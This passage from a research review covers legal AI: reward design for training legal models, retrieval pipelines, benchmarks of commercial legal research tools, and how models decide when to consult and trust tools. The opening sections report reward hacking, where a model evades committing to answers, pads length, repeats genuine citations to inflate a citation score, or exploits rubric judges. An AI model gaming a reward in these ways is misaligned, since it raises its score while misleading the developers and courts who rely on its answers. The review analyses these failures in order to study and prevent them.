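Accuracy fell sharply because the model mostly stopped giving answers that the software could read. About 11% of responses contained a readable answer, and about 66% of those were right, which gives the overall accuracy of 7.2%. The apparent improvement among readable answers is based on only about 35 of them, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among readable answers fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one right out of five. We can't tell from these results whether the model's legal ability changed.

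Sahoo and Shenk named the result the Saul Goodman effect, after the television lawyer, and describe a model that sounds more like a lawyer without committing to an answer. They also point out a simpler explanation, which is that the length limit may have cut off the answer, since it had to come last. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, but the reward increased with length up to about 308 words, and by the end of training the responses filled the whole allowance. Sahoo and Shenk did not repeat the test with a higher limit, which would show how much of the collapse was due to the cutoff.

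The reward itself makes the simpler explanation more likely. Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under a reward of this kind. But the proof assumes that a model can write equally long and ornate text with or without an answer line, and in that case both versions earn the same reward. Never committing earns a higher reward only when committed answers are shorter. Without the limit, a model could add "Answer: Yes" to a long essay without lowering its reward, so the reward did not favor evasive answers.

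The experiment is good evidence that training a model on a bad reward will raise its score while worsening everything the reward leaves out. It is much weaker evidence about Unilaw-R1 or LEGIT, where a correct result earns at least half of the available points. It is also a single training run with one small model and one set of weights.

Some of its practical lessons also apply to better rewards. Sahoo and Shenk's score for detecting this kind of hacking depended mostly on length, so it rose with the reward and was not useful as a warning. A test for hacking has to measure something that the reward doesn't. They also checked whether case names in the trained model's responses looked plausible. All 12 names passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*, so only a search of a case database could separate real citations from false ones.

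Adding a reward for correctness would help only if it exceeded roughly 2, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 and a typical long response late in training scored about 1.0. With a smaller reward, a long empty response would still score higher than a short correct one. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest putting the answer first and rewarding only length that fits within the limit.

### When a sensible reward goes wrong

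Hu and colleagues provide better evidence about rewards that a developer might use in practice. They started with a model already trained on legal examples, kept rewards for correct results throughout, and added the reward for genuine statute citations.

The share of citations that were genuine rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat genuine citations, which increased the number of citations per answer from 3.18 to 12.46. An answer with two genuine citations and one false one scores 0.67 for genuine citations. Repeating a genuine citation nine more times raises that score to 11/12, or 0.92, without removing the false one.

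This failure is much milder than the one in *Better Call Reward*. The model still did the legal task about as well as before, presumably because the other rewards maintained its performance, but the citation reward became weaker evidence of how well the model cited the law. A vendor could truthfully tell a court that 93% of the model's citations were genuine, while a clerk reading the answers would find the same article cited repeatedly, along with some false citations.

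Counting each statute only once would stop the repetition, but a model could then pad its answers with real but irrelevant statutes. Hu and colleagues tried a more general remedy, which turns on one extra reward at a time. When performance on a separate set of questions stops improving, it drops that reward and restores the best earlier version of the model. In the same experiment, citations per answer rose only to 4.27 and the score for applying statutes reached 0.681. The model was better at the task, although the share of genuine citations was lower, at 0.761.

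In this study, at least, most of the improvement came from SFT on good examples, and reinforcement learning added little. On a benchmark of Chinese judgments, SFT raised the average score of the original 8-billion-weight model from 0.641 to 0.767. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone then brought it to 0.768. Adding six extra rewards all at once gave 0.767, and adding them one at a time gave 0.779. The extra rewards covered matters such as format, style and whether the cited statutes supported the conclusion.

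Rubrics can also be hacked. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Hacking occurs when training increases the part due to bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found such hacking in medicine and science. Scores from the training judge and a stronger judge rose together at first, then diverged as the model learned to raise the training judge's scores without writing better answers.

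A better rubric may not be enough to prevent this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a weaker judge used rubrics written by a stronger one, and the models trained with it still learned to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same few. None of these experiments involved law, but LEGIT and LexReward both rely on model judges, so their developers should expect the same problem if training runs long enough. Having lawyers periodically grade a sample of answers would show when the judge's scores begin to diverge from real quality.

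Even a reward that nobody can hack works only during training, so it cannot supply the finished model with a statute passed afterwards.

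## Factual alignment: answers grounded in verified legal sources

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to achieve factual alignment, which is agreement between a system's answers and verified legal sources. It can, for example, supply a statute that Parliament passed after the model's training. Legal publishers began selling RAG research tools in late 2023, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. Tests soon showed that they weren't, and researchers can trace many of the errors to a particular step in the process.

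### One question through the pipeline

Suppose the clerk asks, "The claimant says staff at a council children's home sexually abused and beat him in the 1980s. Is his claim out of time?" The collection holds the Limitation Act 1980, as amended, and several decades of English judgments.

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits these documents into passages, because a whole Act is too long to compare usefully with a two-line question. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used passages of 600 tokens, each repeating 120 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence at the boundary would usually appear whole in at least one passage. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. The Limitation Act sets the three-year limit for injury claims in section 11, but the judge's power to allow a late claim is in section 33. A model that receives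 only the passage with section 11 may conclude that the beating allegation has no chance.

The software then searches the passages, often in two ways. Keyword search gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, and more points for rarer words. It finds exact phrases such as "section 33" well, but it can miss a provision about "limitation" when the clerk has written "out of time". Vector search uses an embedding model, which is trained to turn passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The software converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's list, so it can match "beat him" with "assault".

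The two searches score passages on different scales, so adding the scores would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion merges the lists using only each passage's position:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rankᵢ(d))

Here rankᵢ(d) is the position of passage *d* in the list from search *i*, and the sum runs over the searches. A passage that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. The constant *k* is usually 60. Suppose the searches rank four passages like this:

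| Passage | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2019 judgment applying the old time limit to sexual abuse | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| The new section on child sexual abuse | 4 | 1 | 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.0320 |
| Section 33 | 3 | 5 | 1/63 + 1/65 = 0.0313 |
| Section 11 | 2 | Not found | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

A large *k* favours passages that both searches found. With *k* = 60, a passage in 20th place on both lists scores 0.025 and ranks above one that is first on one list and absent from the other, which scores 0.016. With *k* = 0, the scores would be 0.1 and 1, which would reverse their order.

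If the system passes only the top three results to the model, the model receives an outdated judgment first and does not receive section 11, which governs the beating. The old judgment ranks first because it involves the same facts as the question and neither search accounts for the date. Developers can add filters for court and date, or another model that reorders the results.

Finally, the software assembles a prompt containing the question, the numbered passages, and an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite the passage number after each statement. The model still writes one word at a time, as it would without the passages. Having the text of the new section in the prompt makes the model much more likely to describe it correctly, but nothing forces the model to follow the text. The model also predicts the citation numbers, so they can be wrong too.

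### Four properties of a cited answer

When lawyers say that an answer is "sourced", they may mean any of four things:

- The source exists.
- The source supports the claim.
- The source is good law for this place and date.
- The answer is correct.

An answer can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose an American lawyer asked in 2024 which test courts apply to state restrictions on abortion, and a system replied that a state may not place an "undue burden" on abortion before the fetus is viable, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). The case is real and adopted that test, but the answer is wrong because *Casey* is no longer good law. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

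An answer can accurately cite law that is still in force and be wrong because that law doesn't apply to the case. A system might tell the clerk that the sexual abuse claim is late because section 11 gives injured people three years. Section 11 does contain that rule, but since June 2026 another section has governed claims of child sexual abuse. A correct answer can also cite a source that doesn't support it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about police warnings.

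An answer is grounded if the passages the model received support it, even if the answer is wrong. An answer faithfully based on *Casey*, which has been overruled, can therefore be grounded. Magesh and colleagues use the word more strictly and require the cited source to be law that applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine whether each important claim is supported by its cited authority, given the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. This takes much more work than checking whether a case exists, which is probably why people so often check only that.

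### Citators

Lawyers use citators to check whether a case is still good law. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and records how each one treated it, for example by following, distinguishing or overruling it. Frank Shepard began selling one in Illinois in 1873, and Shepard's is now part of LexisNexis. Westlaw's equivalent, KeyCite, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point.

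A RAG system could use these records to discard flagged cases before they reach the model. But a flag covers the whole case, and a decision that a higher court overruled on one point may still be the leading authority on another. A case without a flag can also repeat a rule that has since been overruled. Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant, relied on such a case when Magesh and colleagues asked it about the undue burden test. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which had a positive Shepard's symbol, and relied on that case's description of *Casey*.

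In several answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any with a red-flag warning. If so, the claims most likely to be false were also the hardest to check, because readers saw neither the citation nor the warning.

### The 2024 test of commercial tools

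Magesh and colleagues compiled 202 questions about American law and registered them before the test, so they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty covered general legal research, including bar exam questions, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on a change in the law. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. In spring 2024 the researchers used the questions to test Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products, and GPT-4 without retrieval.

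They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It was accurate if it was correct and cited proper authority, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citation for a key claim. They also looked for the causes of each hallucination, and one answer could have several.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
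|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But on questions that received a direct answer, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

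The causes of errors differed between products. Lexis+ AI more often relied on the wrong sources. Asked about the "moral wrong" doctrine, which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool often found relevant cases but misread them. In one answer, it treated a company's announcement about its users' property rights as the court's ruling, although the court was only describing the defendant's statement. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

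Retrieval clearly helped on some questions. One was about whether a six-year time limit applied to a certain kind of retaliation claim, and came from a case in which the Supreme Court had found the statute ambiguous. Congress had since changed the statute, and the answer from Lexis+ AI included the change and cited the new provision. A model relying on old case law could easily have missed the change.

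Most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues discuss involve real sources, so the headline range of 17% to 33% is not a rate of invented cases, although *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes it that way. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions, so the range is not the error rate a lawyer would meet in everyday work. The results are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel that August, both after the test.

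### What newer tests show

Some court filings prepared with newer products still contain errors. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October case in which someone admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases do not show how often such errors occur.

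The test most favourable to AI tools is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. When they gave an answer, three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and a group of lawyers working without generative AI got 69%. The lawyers may have lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out things the reference answers included.

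The specialised tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information, because it could search the open web while the legal tools often searched only their own databases. All the products except ChatGPT did worse on questions involving more than one jurisdiction.

These results don't cover the biggest products. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, as the rules allowed. A test that lets vendors withdraw their results will tend to give too favorable a picture of the products that remain. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the participants is its customer.

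*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, which both companies advertise as able to survey the law of all fifty states in minutes. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, using tables compiled by US Department of Labor attorneys as the answer key. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often. Lexis+ AI answered "no" too often and found only 29% of the provisions in the key. The researchers also asked 24 questions in two ways, about three states at a time and about all fifty at once, and Lexis+ AI changed its answer to 12 of them.

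STARA, a research tool built by some of the same researchers, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after they corrected gaps in the answer key, but they did not make the same correction for the commercial products. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so it received less context than the others. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. In a sample of 47 answers where Westlaw AI reported a provision that appeared not to exist, only five were correct.

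Systems that search repeatedly do far better than a model alone, but they are still unreliable. On Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, the best of these systems was fully correct on 42.9% of questions, and no model without tools exceeded 8.7%.

### Can retrieval remove hallucination?

Advertising that legal AI doesn't hallucinate is now close to true, if hallucination only means inventing a source. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions and checked whether the statute sections they cited existed. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented no sections or almost none. The best models did almost as well without the tool. From memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, while the worst small model invented 53% of the sections it cited.

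Even when a legal AI system cites a real source, its answer to a judge can misstate the law. Retrieval guarantees a correct answer only if the collection contains the governing law, the search finds it, the model follows it, and the passage is still law. Small failure rates across these conditions add up. If each condition held for 95% of questions, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 81%. The share of correct answers could be higher, because a model will sometimes answer correctly from memory after a failed search.

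### Is the law in the collection?

Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles written by its publisher's lawyers, which is probably why it failed to give a complete answer to 62% of the questions in the 2024 test. STARA searched only statutes, so it could not find rules about part-time job seekers that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had put in regulations or policy documents.

Verified collections have gaps too. Afane and colleagues examined 181 cases in which STARA had apparently found a provision that did not exist. In 135 of them, the provision was real and the Department of Labor's attorneys had missed it. Many of these provisions concerned whether a state may let people keep benefits it overpaid by mistake. A court that used the department's tables as its verified source would have given claimants answers with the same omissions.

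Gaps also distort measured hallucination rates. A checker that looks up citations in an incomplete database will count some genuine citations as false. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* reports that measured hallucination rates in law depend on how much the reference collection covers. Sometimes the collection has no answer because no court has given one. Before *KHX*, for example, a search for a judgment on whether the new section covers a beating alleged alongside sexual abuse would probably have found nothing.

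### Does the search find it?

Finding the right passage can require legal reasoning. Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI by asking whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence.

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, measured how much the search contributes. They split the Criminal Charge Book, a guide used by judges in the Australian state of Victoria, into 4,876 passages. They wrote 100 difficult questions, deliberately worded differently from the passages, and gave each a reference answer and a supporting passage. They tested all six combinations of three embedding models and two language models, keeping the rest of the system the same.

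| Embedding model | Supporting passage found | Correct, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, with GPT-5.2 | Grounded, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

They sorted the failures by asking three questions in order. If the retrieved passages did not support the answer, they called it a hallucination even if it was correct, which differs from the definition used here. If the passages supported the answer but it was wrong, they checked whether the search had found the supporting passage. They counted the failure as a reasoning error if it had, and as a retrieval error otherwise.

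Butler and Butler found that changing the embedding model altered the share of correct answers by up to 20 percentage points, while changing the language model altered it by two at most. Poor retrieval also made GPT-5.2 more likely to go beyond its sources, with 18% of its answers ungrounded in the worst case and 3% in the best. They conclude that retrieval determines the best performance many legal RAG systems can reach.

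They work for Isaacus, the company that sells the winning embedding model. They have published their data and code, so others can check the result, but GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own. The word "ceiling" is also too strong. With the two weaker embedding models, the search found the supporting passage for about half the questions, but the systems answered about three quarters correctly. They must often have found enough information in other passages or relied on what the model learned in training.

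The finding also depends on which language models they compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both among the strongest available, so a large difference between them was unlikely. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models the exact statute sections that the court had relied on, scores ranged from 1.90 to 8.04 out of 10. A court choosing between two leading models should therefore worry more about the search, but a court that plans to run a small model on its own computers also has to consider how well that model performs.

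Keyword search is still useful despite better embedding models. Das and colleagues compared keyword and vector search using questions that GPT-4 wrote about the EU's data protection regulation and a legal expert checked. Keyword search returned passages supporting 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 65% to 67% for vector search. Their results for Luxembourg's civil code, in French, are hard to interpret because the keyword search score varied from 65% to 91% depending on which model wrote the answer, although the same search should return the same passages each time. Legal questions often repeat the statute's words, which helps keyword search, but Butler and Butler removed that advantage from their questions. Since a court will receive questions that repeat the statute's words and questions that don't, it makes sense to run both searches and merge the results.

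### Does the model follow it?

Das and colleagues broke each answer into claims (the smallest statements that make sense on their own) and compared every claim with the reference answer and the retrieved passages. This can reveal a single false sentence in an otherwise good paragraph. They tested eight systems on 317 questions from the two sources.

In every system, claims that did not match the reference answer came more often from relevant passages than from irrelevant ones. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the English questions, 49.6% of claims matched the reference answer. Another 47.5% did not match it but had support in a relevant passage, and about 3% came from irrelevant passages or had no support. Das and colleagues infer that models misread or overgeneralise good sources. That is probably part of the explanation, and it fits the errors Magesh and colleagues found in Westlaw's tool.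 But the method counts a true statement as incorrect if the reference answer doesn't mention it, so many of the 47.5% may be extra detail.

Das and colleagues tested whether a second program, based on an older version of GPT-4, could catch misreadings by comparing each claim with its source. They then compared its verdicts with a legal expert's. The program was reasonably good at recognising supported claims, but it found only 1 of the 7 contradictions in the English material and 8 of the 24 in the French, and most of its warnings were false alarms. The samples are small, and a newer model might do better. Still, contradictions are the errors a court most needs to catch, so a vendor that relies on automatic checking should report how many of them its checker finds.

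A model can read the law carefully and still apply it wrongly. In the *NitiBench+* test where models received the sections the court used, proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and open-weight models in 39% to 79%. Retrieval can't have caused these errors, because the models already had the sections they needed.

### Is it still the law?

Most tests understate the problem of outdated law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that about half cited at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. In the Supreme Court, the figure was 67%. They also reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, and none graded models on whether they used the right version of the law.

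Their own benchmark has 1,670 cases and includes two versions of each cited section, the text in force on the day of the decision and the current text. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the section did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the old text reached the same result as the court, but it awarded the sister the money when given the current text.

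The researchers gave 13 open-weight models the correct section of the law, in either its current version or the version that applied to the case, and graded their answers on the 10-point scale used for Thai bar exams. Using the current version lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points when the amendment had changed the relevant rule, but did not lower them when it had changed only the wording. When the legislature had repealed the law, so that the current collection had no text to show, scores fell by an average of 0.79 points. These averages look small, partly because the weaker models made poor use of either version, but in a case like the sister's, the version used determines the outcome.

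Where the rule had changed, the models cited the wrong version of the right section, so the match between the sections they cited and those the court cited fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A check of section numbers would therefore miss most of these errors.

The remedy is to store every version of a law with its dates and have the software search only the text in force on the relevant day. With such an index, models that ran their own searches gained 0.47 points on repealed law and 0.11 on amended law. They gained more when the researchers supplied the sections directly, because the dated search found the right sections only 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the search of current law.

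A legislature may leave an expired rule in the code, so removing repealed text doesn't remove every outdated rule. Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and STARA cited it when answering how the state calculates benefits.

Someone also has to specify which date the software should use. *NitiBench+* uses the date of the court's decision, which would work for the sexual abuse claim against the children's home, because the June 2026 reform applies to past abuse. A filter set to the 1980s, when the abuse took place, would return the wrong rule. For a French claim that arose in 2000, a search limited to the law in force on one day would leave out part of the answer, because the model needs the thirty-year rule, the five-year rule that replaced it in 2008, and the provision that connects them.

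## Tool-model alignment: when to consult a source and when to trust it

The French claim from 2000 needs three provisions from two periods, and a system that searches once will probably miss one of them. An agent, a model that calls tools repeatedly and chooses each step based on the results so far, could find all three. It could search the law of 2000, see that the rule changed in 2008, and search again. Whether it does so depends on the model's choices, and researchers now train and test models on those choices.

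The phrase "tool-model alignment" has no settled meaning. *AgentAlign* (2025) describes a method called ToolAlign, which aims to make tool use helpful, harmless and autonomous. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, want a model to call a tool when it doesn't know the answer and not otherwise. In this section, the phrase means the fit between what a model knows, when it calls a tool, and how far it relies on the result.

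For the clerk's question about the children's home, tool-model alignment depends on three decisions. The model has to decide whether to look up the time limit or answer from memory (what its weights encode). If it looks up the limit, it has to choose a tool and write a query. If the statute it finds sets no limit for sexual abuse but its memory gives a limit of three years, it has to decide which to follow.

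### When is a call worth making?

Suppose an answer from memory is right with probability *p*, and an answer that relies on the tool is right with probability *t*. A wrong answer costs *L*, and a call costs *c* in money and delay. Answering from memory then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − t)L + c. The call is worth making when

(t − p) × L > c

Suppose the model answers questions about English time limits correctly 70% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with a statute database. A wrong answer costs the court £2,000 in wasted work, and a search costs 10p. Searching saves 0.25 × £2,000 = £500 on average. At these costs, the model should search even if the database improves its chance of being right by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The price of a search hardly ever matters in legal work, so the decision depends on whether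 *t*, the model's accuracy with the database, is greater than *p*, its accuracy from memory.

Xu and colleagues penalize tool use much more heavily. They score a model by its accuracy, with a right answer worth 1, and subtract 0.2 for each use of a calculator, 0.4 for a search engine and 0.6 for a stronger reasoning model. Under the rule above, a search is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 40 percentage points, so the model in the example should answer from memory and be wrong 30% of the time. That may be sensible for trivia, which they used along with arithmetic and mathematics problems, but not for a court. They also rank a right answer without a tool above a right answer with one. A judge would reverse that order, because a search produces a source that the judge and the parties can check.

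Applying the rule requires the value of *p* for the specific question, because an average can be badly misleading. A model may be 99% reliable on the time limit for suing over a car crash and nearly useless on a statutory section that came into force after its training. Xu and colleagues estimate *p* by asking the model the same question many times and measuring either how often its answers agree with one another or how often they are right. They then fine-tune the model to call a tool when the estimate is low.

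Measuring agreement between a model's answers doesn't require an answer key, but it fails when the law has changed since training. A model whose training text ends in 2025 will output "three years" for the sexual abuse claim every time, and this consistency will be mistaken for knowledge. Checking against correct answers also worked better in their experiments. Their method cut tool use by nearly half compared with letting the models decide freely, with similar accuracy.

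### Calls that don't help

A court could avoid estimating *p* by having the model look up every statement of law, but evidence from mathematics suggests that unnecessary tool calls can make models less accurate. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models school arithmetic problems, first without tools and then with the option of using them. On problems that a model could usually solve alone, the models made 0.93 calls on average, and most became less accurate. Average accuracy for six leading models fell from 93.2% to 86.4%. On hard problems, the same models improved from 16.4% to 46.0%.

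Part of both changes probably comes from how Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems. They classed a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight tries without tools. Some of those successes were luck, which a second run would not repeat, with or without tools.

Training on checkable rewards can encourage a model to overuse tools. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary call doesn't lower it, and in one training run the number of calls rose by 65%. Zeng and colleagues then rewarded making fewer calls as well as answering correctly, which cut calls by about two thirds in a model with 7 billion weights without reducing its accuracy. A court shouldn't copy that remedy without changes, since a search that only confirms what the model would have answered anyway still gives the judge something to cite.

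Models can also make too few tool calls. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* identifies cases where a model recognises that a question requires a tool but does not call it. A developer who wants a lookup for every statement of law should therefore enforce this in software rather than rely on an instruction to the model.

### Choosing the tool and writing the query

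*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, distinguishes choosing an unsuitable tool from misusing a suitable one. It calls both mistakes "tool hallucinations", which is a wider use of "hallucination" than the one here. A model could make either mistake with a program that calculates limitation dates. For the beating allegation, the three years run from the claimant's 18th birthday, so the model would misuse the program if it entered the date of the beating as the start. For the sexual abuse allegation, the program is unsuitable because no fixed period applies any more.

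The second mistake is easy to make because the clerk's file contains a date of birth and a date of claim, the inputs the program needs. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) found that, in general tasks, models called an irrelevant tool more often when the question could fill more of its input fields, with error rates as high as 90.44%. A developer could reduce the risk by adding a required field for the type of claim, so that the program can reject a claim for sexual abuse.

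### When the tool contradicts memory

Suppose the tool and the model's memory give different answers to a yes-or-no question, so that exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the tool is right is

t(1 − p) / (t(1 − p) + p(1 − t))

With *p* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.95, this comes to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. In a conflict, the tool is more likely to be right if *t* is greater than *p*. The conflict is still worth reporting to the reader, because the tool's answer is wrong 11% of the time after a disagreement, compared with 2% when the tool and memory agree. A clerk with limited time should check the answers with conflicts first.

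Models rarely report such conflicts. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 542 factual questions from outside law. They first made each model give its best guess from memory. Then they repeated the question and supplied the right answer, a plausible wrong answer, an error message or nothing as the tool result, so they knew in every case whether the memory, the tool, both or neither was right.

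When the models' memory was right and the tool was wrong, the four models trained to follow instructions kept the right answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When their memory was wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1%. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0%. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool results and found that none mentioned the disagreement.

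Following the tool so often is defensible, because a model that always followed a tool with 95% reliability would be right 95% of the time, and the models weren't told how reliable the tool was. The models' silence is harder to defend, because a clerk who reads the answer can't tell that the model would have answered differently without the tool. A larger model, with 70 billion weights, kept the right answer somewhat more often, in 21% of cases.

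Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied conflicts that arise naturally. They gave seven models questions in mathematics, science and other general subjects, and had them answer each question twice, once from memory alone and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of questions. Only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of questions, and only the answer from memory was right on 2.7%. For QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, the two answers differed on 75.4% of questions. Only the answer from memory was right on 33.4%, and only the tool-based answer was right on 5.6%.

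Always following the tool would therefore have helped GPT-4o and badly hurt QwQ. Cheng and colleagues list misuse of tools among the causes of conflict, which may explain much of QwQ's result. So *t* measures a model and a tool together. A limitation calculator with perfect arithmetic can still give the wrong deadline if the model enters the wrong dates, so a court can't rely on a vendor's test of the calculator without the model.

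Attempts to train models to judge when to trust a tool have had mixed results. Varlamov and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples where they should sometimes follow the tool and sometimes reject it. The training made gemma-2-9b-it 17.0 points better at keeping right answers and 5.6 points better at following tools that were right. It made Mistral-7B 41.8 points better at keeping right answers but 27.6 points worse at following tools that were right, because the model had learned to distrust tools in general.

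Instructions had similar side effects. When asked to assess which source was more likely to be correct, Llama-3.1-8B kept its correct answers 32 points more often but followed correct tools 9 points less often. It also became much more likely to invent an answer when the tool returned an error, and its rate of declining to answer in those cases fell by 54 points. An instruction to withhold the answer and flag the conflict cut its use of correct tools from 88% to 24%.

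These experiments used encyclopaedic and mathematical questions. In the closest legal test, by Molfetta and colleagues, subtly altered documents misled a model about EU law, which suggests that models defer to false legal sources too. Until models can weigh sources better, a court gains more by making the source reliable and having separate software record any difference between the model's answers with and without it.

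### LegalSearch-R1 and the law of the right year

In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called LegalSearch-R1 to look up Chinese law as it stood at the relevant time. Their main example is Article 74 of the Criminal Law, which lists offenders who cannot receive probation. The 2009 version excludes repeat offenders, and the 2023 version also excludes ringleaders of criminal groups, whom the legislature added in 2011. A case from 2010 falls under the older version, so a model that applied the current article would wrongly deny probation to a ringleader, even if it recited that article perfectly.

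One test asked models to recite an article of law as it stood on a given date. Law students had identified provisions that changed substantially across 13 versions of three Chinese codes between 2000 and 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones. Existing search agents could have looked up the right version, but they seldom put a date in their queries.

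#### The dated index

LegalSearch-R1 has a collection of 16 major statutes in all their historical versions. Each version of an article is labelled with the dates it took effect and ceased to apply. When the agent sends a query such as "2004 notarized will", a second model extracts any dates, article numbers and legal terms. The software keeps only the versions in force at some point in that period and ranks them by merging the results of three searches with rank fusion. The agent can also search the web and read pages for court practice and commentary.

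The second model turns a bare year into a range from 1 January to 31 December. If the law changed during that year, both versions pass the filter. A similar index of English law would return both the old and new time limits for sexual abuse claims for the query "2026", so the agent would need to supply the exact date.

#### The reward

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, with GRPO on 3,584 questions in seven tasks, with eight attempts at each question. An attempt earned 1 if it gave the right answer and followed the required format, which included a research plan in the first step, and 0 otherwise. A recited article counted as right if its overlap with the official text scored at least 0.95. For questions from people seeking legal advice, a model judge had to accept both the answer and its legal basis.

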